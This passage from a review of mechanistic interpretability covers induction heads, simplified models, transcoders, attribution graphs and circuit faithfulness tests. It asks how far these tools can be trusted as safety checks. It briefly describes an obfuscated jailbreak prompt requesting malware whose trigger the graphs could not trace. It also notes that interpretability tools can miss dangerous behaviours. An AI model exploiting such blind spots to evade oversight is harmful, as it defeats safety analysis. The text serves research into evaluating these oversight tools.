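But heads that score high on induction also tend to score high as function vector heads. In most models, the top induction heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by function vector score. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still did damage when they spared the top induction heads. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind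 had similar effects, so a study of that model alone would have missed the difference.

The result also depends on the definition of in-context learning. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason for the conflicting conclusions. The original finding therefore holds up better for predicting ordinary text than for learning a task from examples.

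Self-repair could explain part of the result, since the intact function vector heads may have compensated for the missing induction heads. Induction heads may also matter more during training than afterward. They appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, compared with step 16,000 for function vector heads, and some function vector heads began as induction heads. So a finding from a small model can describe a stage that larger models pass through.

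### Compressed copies that fail on unfamiliar inputs

An analyst can simplify a trained model instead of building a small one. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simplified copies still behave like the original model on new kinds of input.

Researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The trained models appeared to use the first attention layer to work out the nesting depth at each position and the second to find the most recent bracket at the right depth.

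The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- **Singular value decomposition (SVD)** finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept only the top few directions of the keys and queries, the vectors that determine attention.
- **Clustering** sorts the keys and queries into groups. They replaced each vector with the center of its group.
- **One-hot attention** puts all of a head's attention on the highest-scoring position, with no spreading.

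The SVD and clustering copies were fitted to 1,000 training sequences, while one-hot attention needs no data. On new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, the SVD copy needed only four dimensions to match the original model's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but both the SVD and clustering copies often disagreed with it.

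The copy with one-hot attention erred in the other direction, doing slightly better than the original model on nesting deeper than 10 levels, where the original's accuracy was about 75%. It matched the original on unfamiliar patterns.

Compression can discard a low-variance feature that a model needs. Suppose one number in each key is +10 or −10 depending on whether the depth is odd or even, and a second is +1 or −1 and separates depth 3 from depth 5. If the two vary independently, the first accounts for 100 ÷ 101, or 99%, of the variance. A one-dimensional copy keeps the first number and drops the second, so it can distinguish depth 4 from depth 5 but not depth 3 from depth 5. If familiar sequences rarely require telling depth 3 from depth 5, the copy looks nearly perfect on them. Friedman and colleagues similarly found that simplified vectors captured coarse features, such as whether depth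 was odd or even, but lost finer ones that the model needed for new structures.

Fitting the copy to more varied data might help, but the copy could still omit a feature that accounts for little variance. Analysts also can't collect examples of situations nobody has anticipated.

The researchers repeated the SVD test on four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified copies agreed with the original models less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement was not clearly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because other clues in human-written code reveal which bracket comes next. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that behaved like an induction head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the unfamiliar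 languages.

Errors in either direction matter for safety. If a compressed copy can't perform a dangerous task in a new setting, an analyst may wrongly conclude that the model can't either. If an idealized copy keeps refusing harmful requests in long, complicated conversations, the analyst may trust refusals that fail in the real model. High agreement on familiar prompts would not reveal either error. The experiments used small models and simplified one attention head at a time, so they don't show how large the gap would be in a current model. Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would widen the gap.

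### Did an early vision model mislead the field?

A stand-in can also make networks look harder to understand than they are. Researchers did much of the early mechanistic analysis on InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The leading explanation for them was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. This led many researchers to study sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins instead of neurons.

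In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had drawn the wrong lesson from InceptionV1. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped do the original research on the network. The essay's working hypothesis is that architectural flaws in the network's later layers caused the tangled neurons, and that weak tools made the problem worse.

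The main evidence is a retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and training data but an improved architecture. In the new version, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly easy to interpret. In smaller versions, a neuron covered a broader concept, such as cars in general, instead of a mixture of unrelated ones.

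Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons. If the network stored the car feature in those neurons, later neurons should recover it from their combined activity, but Cammarata found none that did.

This is good evidence that InceptionV1 was unrepresentative of vision models, but we can infer little from it about language models. The essay's evidence on language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. It estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on what counts as one function and how weak an activation must be before the analyst ignores it.

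In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Replies in November 2026 challenged how far this result extends. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An analyst who wants to read every neuron behind a prediction therefore has more work in a larger model. These measurements don't show whether each neuron has a single function,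 and inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) partly supports Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes "John" in the output for both.

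Evidence from InceptionV1 itself suggests the opposite. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons. It also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Flaws in the later layers can't easily explain these results.

Both sides also need to distinguish polysemantic neurons from superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars doesn't prove superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents one concept as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there is no superposition because the network has as many neurons as concepts and the two directions don't interfere.

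The most useful objection for safety concerns the choice of inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asked for tests on new patterns, gibberish, jailbreaks and tokens known to cause strange behavior. Friedman and colleagues had already shown that a description that works on familiar text can fail on such inputs.

### When a stand-in is legitimate evidence

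A stand-in can show that a mechanism is possible, suggest where to look in a full model, or test a method against a known answer, as the transformer compiled from a program did for ablation. A claim about how a full model works needs a test of transfer:

1. Define the component in a way that applies to both models. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens, which works at any size.
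2. Remove it from the full model, and compare the damage with that from removing random components and the most plausible rivals.
3. Measure the behavior named in the claim, because a related measure can reverse the result.
4. Repeat the test on unfamiliar inputs and, if the claim covers a range of model sizes, across that range.

The equivalent for a compressed copy is to report how often it agrees with the original on each kind of unfamiliar input, including the cases where the copy does better, because an average over all inputs can hide a failure on the few that matter.

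Even a successful transfer test supports only the claim that the mechanism is present in the full model and matters there. It can't rule out other mechanisms, because an attention-only model has no MLP layers and so can't reveal mechanisms that depend on them.

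## What do sparse replacement models and attribution graphs leave out?

Sparse replacement models include the MLP layers that attention-only models omit, but they never reproduce those layers completely. Their attribution graphs also treat the attention patterns as fixed. An analyst therefore needs to know how much of the model's computation a graph leaves out before relying on it.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

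In the notation of *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation a as

a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x_D d_D + ε

Each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each x is that feature's value on the current input. The features far outnumber the entries in a, but nearly all the x values are zero. The error ε is the part of a that the sum misses. Training penalizes both large errors and active features.

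The sparsity penalty can distort the features, because the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by leaving out a general feature when a more specific one is active. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Gemma-2-2B in which a feature that identified words beginning with S did not activate on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" carried the information instead. Removing the "short" feature lowered the correct letter's logit, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. An analyst who watched only the S feature would have thought that the model had not detected the initial S.

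Features with convincing labels may also reveal little about the model. Shi and colleagues recount a test in which a language model used each feature's label to predict when the feature would be active. Autoencoders with some weights held at or near random values scored 0.87, close to the 0.90 scored by fully trained autoencoders.

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, not how the model computed it. To trace a feature's effect on later features, an analyst still has to account for the nonlinear function in each MLP layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) avoids this by using transcoders, which take an MLP layer's input and predict its output. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that this introduced a new risk. A transcoder with clear features and a small error can still reach the right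 output by a different computation from the model's, whereas an autoencoder that meets the same criteria at least gives a valid description of the activation.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest version for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable Anthropic model, a version with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

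### Building the local replacement model

To analyze a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which is valid only for that prompt:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns, normalization divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's prediction.
3. Hold the attention patterns and divisors at their saved values, which turns attention and normalization into fixed linear maps.
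4. At every layer and token position, subtract the predicted MLP output from the saved one and add the difference back as a constant. This constant is the error node.

In the resulting attribution graph, an edge's weight is the source feature's value multiplied by its linear effect on the target. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input, before the threshold that determines whether the feature is active.

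Suppose an MLP layer writes 3.0 in some direction and the transcoder predicts 2.4. The error node supplies the remaining 0.6. Error nodes correct every layer this way, so the final logits match the original model's exactly. They would also match if the transcoder always predicted zero, because the error nodes would then supply the entire MLP output. The match follows from the subtraction in step 4, so it isn't evidence that anyone has understood the model.

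The local replacement model can stop matching the original model as soon as something changes. Suppose an analyst suppresses an earlier feature, and the real MLP output falls to 1.0 while the transcoder's prediction falls only to 1.8. The error node still adds 0.6, so the local replacement model gives 2.4 rather than 1.0.

### How the replacement behaves without help

Without the error nodes, and with attention and normalization recomputed rather than held fixed, the replacement model has to produce the output on its own. Ameisen and colleagues found that, under these conditions, their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model agreed with the original's most likely next token in 50% of cases. They excluded the easiest cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The disagreement arises partly because each layer's error alters the input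 to the next.

The researchers also put the error nodes back into the replacement model, froze attention in both it and the original model, and made the same small changes inside each. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The directions diverged gradually, while the sizes of the effects could become wildly different. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization divisors partly cause these size errors. Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better but showed signs of being slightly less faithful under these changes.

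The graphs did better at ranking effects. On 20 prompts, the researchers removed each feature in turn and measured the response of later features. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This is high enough to help an analyst choose which features to test, but it doesn't make the predicted effect sizes reliable.

### Two scores for a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence runs through features and how much through error nodes. The first step in computing both is to take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the weights into each node so that they add up to 1.

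- The **completeness score** is the share of a node's input that comes from anything other than error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.
- The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens without ending at an error node.

Suppose three features form a chain from a token to the output. At each of the four links, 90% of the input comes from the previous node and 10% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.90, but the replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, because about a third of the influence on the output originates in error nodes.

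*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 100 prompts in November 2026. The transcoders differ in how they select active features.

| Selection of active features | Active per token | MLP variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
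| Learned threshold for each feature | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Total shared across a training batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Fixed number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

Even in the best case, 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. The transcoder with learned thresholds had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. With more active features, more of the influence can bypass the error nodes, whether or not those features describe the model better.

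The averages also hide variation between layers. With a fixed number of features per layer, the unexplained variance was over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of the model's 36, and the best transcoder lowered it there by less than two percentage points. The test set excluded any prompt in which the correct next token had already appeared, so the scores don't cover simple copying, which relies heavily on attention.

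A person reading a graph sees still less of the model. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so analysts prune it. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. The simplified diagrams in their paper show only part of the pruned graph.

### When a shortcut improves the score

When paths are shorter, influence has fewer chances to come from an error node. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer, although the completeness scores were almost equal (0.80 and 0.78). In another example, paths averaged 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

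Skipping steps is harmless if the model is only repeating the same feature from layer to layer. But a transcoder can also skip a step that the model really takes, which makes the explanation worse while the score improves. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, showed this with a two-layer network that they had built by hand to compute

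(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs and the second combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using a single second-layer feature. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for the two layers recovered both steps.

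The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the length of a feature's output vectors concatenated across layers, so a feature that writes equally to four layers incurs only twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer (√4 = 2), while four separate features would incur four times the penalty. Lange and colleagues propose penalizing each layer separately. A reader who had tried this on Qwen3 replied that it made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers.

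Lange and colleagues also found conflicting explanations of how a real model, Gemma-2-2B, completes the text of the MIT software license with the word "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs appeared to contribute to the answer. These features were also active on a made-up license, and suppressing them shifted the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features and made the completion look like pure memorization. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because the correct mechanism is unknown. The difference matters because a general mechanism will affect the model's behavior on new text, while a memorized one may not.

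Lange and colleagues argue that a shortcut matters even if it never leads to wrong predictions, because two different computations can give the same output on every input, and a transcoder is meant to show which one the model uses. One objection is that a shortcut matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and this has some force when the safety question is about future behavior. But an analyst who can't test every input has to rely on the mechanism being right.

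Per-layer transcoders can also learn mechanisms that the original model doesn't have. Olah trained one to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. When one data point, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that exact point, although the original layer treats each number independently and has memorized nothing. The transcoder learned this feature because using one feature instead of three reduced the sparsity penalty. Training the transcoder to match the layer's slopes as well as its outputs removed the false feature. Olah presents this as a preliminary result from a toy problem.

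### What the errors contain

The errors have structure, so they matter more than random noise would. In experiments summarized by Shi and colleagues, Engels and coauthors tried to predict a sparse autoencoder's error from the activation it was reconstructing. A linear formula accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error's individual entries, averaged over entries, and 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. These results suggest that autoencoders repeatedly miss some of the same things, but don't prove that the errors contain readable features.

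Making the autoencoder larger may not be enough. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and coauthors fitted the formula

unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. The 18.6% floor is extrapolated from the measured sizes, so a different method could do better.

A small share of variance can have a large effect on behavior. Shi and colleagues report that in Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens, the part of a concept's vector that the lens picked out contained a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. Replacing that part with the corresponding part of another concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while replacing the much larger remainder did so in 5%. An autoencoder that explains 90% of the variance could therefore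 still miss a part that strongly affects behavior.

Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with an attempted jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. It asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware, using misspellings and random capitals, and the model refused. The graph showed active refusal features at the start of the response, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was unlike the transcoder's usual training text, but attackers have good reason to write unusual prompts.

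### A transcoder that outlives its model

Developers keep training their models, but may want to keep using an old transcoder because training a new one takes a lot of computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited the weights of several MLP layers in Gemma-2-2B to change one fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They then built attribution graphs for the edited model using a transcoder trained on the original. Over 20 trials, on prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts.

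Friedman and Song attribute the gap to error nodes absorbing what the old transcoder could no longer model, though they acknowledge inferring this from two overall scores. Some gap would arise anyway, because losses compound along a path. In the four-link chain, reducing each link from 90% to 84% lowers the completeness score by 0.06 and the replacement score by 0.16. Training the transcoder further on general text from the edited model did not restore the replacement score.

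An analyst who monitored only completeness could easily miss that the transcoder was outdated on the knowledge that had changed. The experiment covered single facts in a small model. It would be worth repeating after fine-tuning that changes a dangerous behavior, since developers are likely to reuse analysis tools then.

### Why did the head attend there?

Even a perfect transcoder would leave the attention patterns unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". The attribution graph showed features for the earlier "Sally" feeding directly into the answer. It did not show why the model attended to that word instead of another, which is the main thing an account of induction has to explain.

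The same problem occurred with a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. The graph attributed the answer "B" to the earlier letter "B" and left out the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover some of what is missing. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the product of a query from the current position and a key from the position it may attend to. Both are linear functions of the residual stream, so the analyst can rewrite each as a sum of features and multiply out:

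attention score = sum over all pairs of (query feature i × key feature j) + terms for biases and errors

If each position has 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs to rank. The analyst also works out how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, to find the heads whose scores need explaining.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to features that marked an option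 as correct.

The method explains attention scores but not the full attention pattern, because the softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores of other words, and analysts still have to find such effects by hand. The method also replaces transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear. Attributions through those layers are gradients, so they may hold only very close to the original prompt.

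Attribution graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when their inactivity helps explain the model's output. In Ameisen and colleagues' work on made-up answers, features for familiar names suppressed other features that would have led the model to say it couldn't answer. Because the graph didn't show the suppressed features, the researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". An analyst investigating why a model complied with a harmful request would face the same difficulty if the model complied because a refusal feature failed to activate.

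### Graphs as hypotheses

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), written by researchers from five organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, defends attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses to test by intervention. Several groups had by then reproduced many of the original findings. For example, Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" partly by activating features for Texas and then Austin, and partly through a direct route from Dallas to Austin. It would be hard to guess from the answer alone that the model uses both routes.

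The team also says that error nodes are sometimes too common for a graph to be useful, and that a graph shows how a model handled one prompt, not its general method. Other research suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, but attribution graphs show lookup tables for particular combinations of numbers. Shi and colleagues report that in Anthropic's main study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

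The strength of this defense depends on how demanding the interventions are. Ameisen and colleagues point out that suppressing a feature while attention is frozen is almost certain to affect the features directly connected to it, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. Only effects further along the chain really test the graph. They usually changed groups of features together and reported the layer where the effect was largest. They also often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. Such tests can confirm that a group of features pushes the answer in the expected direction, but not that the strengths in the graph are correct or that it includes every cause.

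Feature labels need testing too. In a study of addition, researchers could check a feature's response to every pair of numbers up to 99, and found they had mislabeled some features from ordinary text examples. They had labeled one "the sum ends in 5", but it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to refusal, where nobody can list all the possible inputs.

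Interventions work best for checking a mechanism that the graph shows. If the mechanism is inside an error node or behind a frozen attention pattern, the graph contains no feature for the analyst to intervene on.

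## Does a high faithfulness score show that an explanation is right?

Analysts usually defend a circuit by reporting its faithfulness score. A high score is evidence that the circuit is right, since random sets of connections usually do much worse. But a circuit can score well even when it leaves out part of the mechanism, when its errors on different prompts cancel, or when many other circuits would score just as well.

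### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The researchers who found the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit held it to three standards:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone scores about as well as the full model.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model still score alike after the analyst removes the same components from both.
- **Minimality:** every component in the circuit makes a difference, at least once certain others are gone.

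Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer and needs only one of them. A circuit containing only the first route is perfectly faithful but incomplete. An analyst can detect this by removing the first route from both the circuit and the model. The circuit then has nothing left, but the model still answers correctly through the second route. If the two routes produced a dangerous behavior, a developer who disabled only the first would not stop it.

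Completeness is hard to check, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets that an analyst could remove. The IOI researchers tried removing random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found only small gaps between the circuit and the model. When they chose heads one at a time to widen the gap, it reached as much as 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original score.

They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that make the correct answer less likely. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the published circuit's score differed by 0.46. The simpler circuit was therefore more faithful, even though it was easier to show that it was incomplete.

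### Errors that cancel

Faithfulness scores often compare averages over many prompts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel:

| Prompt | Full model's score | Circuit's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the fully ablated model scores 0 on both prompts, the circuit's average faithfulness is 3 ÷ 3, or 100%. Yet the circuit's score is off by 2 on each prompt, which is two thirds of the model's average score. An analyst would see this error by instead averaging the absolute differences between the circuit's and the model's scores.

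KL divergence also avoids the problem because it can't be negative, but averaging it over inputs can still hide a rare failure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work in which the IOI circuit failed systematically on some types of harmless input.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit only identifies which parts of a model matter. An explanation also claims what those parts do, and causal scrubbing tests that claim. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe it as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information is present at each part of a model and how the model combines it. It has three steps:

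1. State what information each component carries.
2. Work out which inputs should then give interchangeable activations.
3. Swap activations between those inputs and check whether the behavior stays the same.

Suppose an analyst claims that an attention head registers only whether a request is harmful. Replacing its output on a request for malware with its output on a request for poison should then leave the model's behavior unchanged. If the behavior changes, the head must carry something else that the model uses. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, applies this kind of test to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether parentheses match.

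A vague explanation can pass too easily. If the analyst claims that every detail of every activation matters, no swaps are allowed, so the behavior can't change and the explanation passes. Passing is therefore stronger evidence when the explanation permits many swaps. The result may also be an average over prompts, in which case errors can again cancel.

Geiger (2025) explains how causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis all fit within a theory called causal abstraction. Roughly, in this theory an explanation is right if changing a step in it has the same result as changing the corresponding part of the network.

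### Which published circuits pass statistical tests?

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar standards into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
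- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should usually matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
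| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and documentation circuits come from toy transformers, while the two that failed every test, IOI and greater-than, come from GPT-2 Small. Those two were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, or about half of the greater-than circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness.

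Passing the equivalence and independence tests is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes when no difference is detected, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the errors. In the two-prompt example, the circuit outperforms the model on one prompt and underperforms it on the other. Over many such prompts, it would pass despite being off by 2 on each one.

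### Tests against known answers

For most behaviors in a trained language model, nobody knows the true circuit. InterpBench avoids this problem with small, partly synthetic models whose circuits researchers specified in advance. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four circuit-finding methods on ten InterpBench tasks and on four tasks in ordinary language models, including IOI:

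- **EAP** applies attribution patching to connections.
- **EAP-IG** does the same with integrated gradients.
- **ACDC** removes connections one at a time, using exact patching to decide which to keep.
- **Edge-SP** learns which connections to keep by optimization.

Every circuit had the same number of connections as the known or published one. The researchers then measured how often each circuit's answers matched the full model's on new prompts.

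| Source of the circuit | Agreement with the model, ten InterpBench tasks | Agreement with the model, IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Known or published circuit | 97.3% to 100% | 99.0% |
| EAP | 25.8% to 99.7% | 90.5% |
| EAP-IG | 99.7% to 100% | 98.1% |
| ACDC | 96.6% to 99.4% | 94.7% |
| Edge-SP | 93.9% to 100% | 85.6% |

EAP-IG did best on InterpBench, and on nine of the ten tasks its circuits scored higher on average than the known circuit. A circuit of the same size that outscores the known one must contain different connections, so a high score was not a sign that the method had recovered the mechanism the researchers built in. Part of the explanation may be that Geng and colleagues had to convert the known circuits from lists of components to lists of connections, which they did by keeping every outgoing connection of each component. Some of those connections may be unused, which would allow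 a different circuit of the same size to score higher.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that EAP-IG also had the best average performance on MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. But the paper's results show that success on a benchmark may not carry over to a new task. On a copying task in the larger Pythia models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

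### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Better search methods help only if better circuits score higher. To test whether they do, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method for the same task. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts and its behavior on another 100, mostly by how often it gave the same answer as the model.

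On the four tasks in ordinary language models, the more faithful circuit under resample ablation behaved worse in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss from choosing the wrong circuit was small, at 0.87 to 1.96 percentage points. Zero ablation could make the problem much worse. When the researchers edited the published greater-than circuit to produce candidates and scored them with zero ablation, the more faithful candidate behaved worse in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

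Changing the scoring formula did not solve the problem. Scores based on the logit difference and the probability difference led to similar mistakes, and in 1,354 comparisons the worse circuit scored higher under all three formulas.

Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to "context distortion". Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, which may impair one circuit more than another. They chose 100 pairs with a persistent error and restored some of the intact model's signals to both circuits in each pair. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so there were many chances to find a reversal, but a reversal counted only if it also held on new prompts.

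The test of behavior also has a weakness, because the researchers judged which circuit was worse using resample ablation, which also alters the circuit's inputs. KL divergence and agreement also measure different things, since a tiny shift in probabilities can change the top answer and a large shift can leave it unchanged. The experiments therefore show that reasonable scores often disagree about which circuit is better, but not how often the favored circuit has the wrong mechanism.

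### How much a circuit depends on the prompts and settings

Repeating a search on slightly different data can produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested EAP-IG on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. From each dataset they drew 100 new ones by sampling its prompts with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also tried fresh prompts from the same generator, and paraphrases. They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard overlap:

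overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

| Change to the data | Average overlap | Prompts on which the circuit and the model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| Fresh prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 connections with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 connections. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

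Some of the variation comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small by exact patching, and the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. Attribution patching added more noise, and the standard deviation of its estimates often exceeded the mean. The averages are therefore uncertain, and small changes in them can produce a visibly different circuit because a cutoff determines which connections are included.

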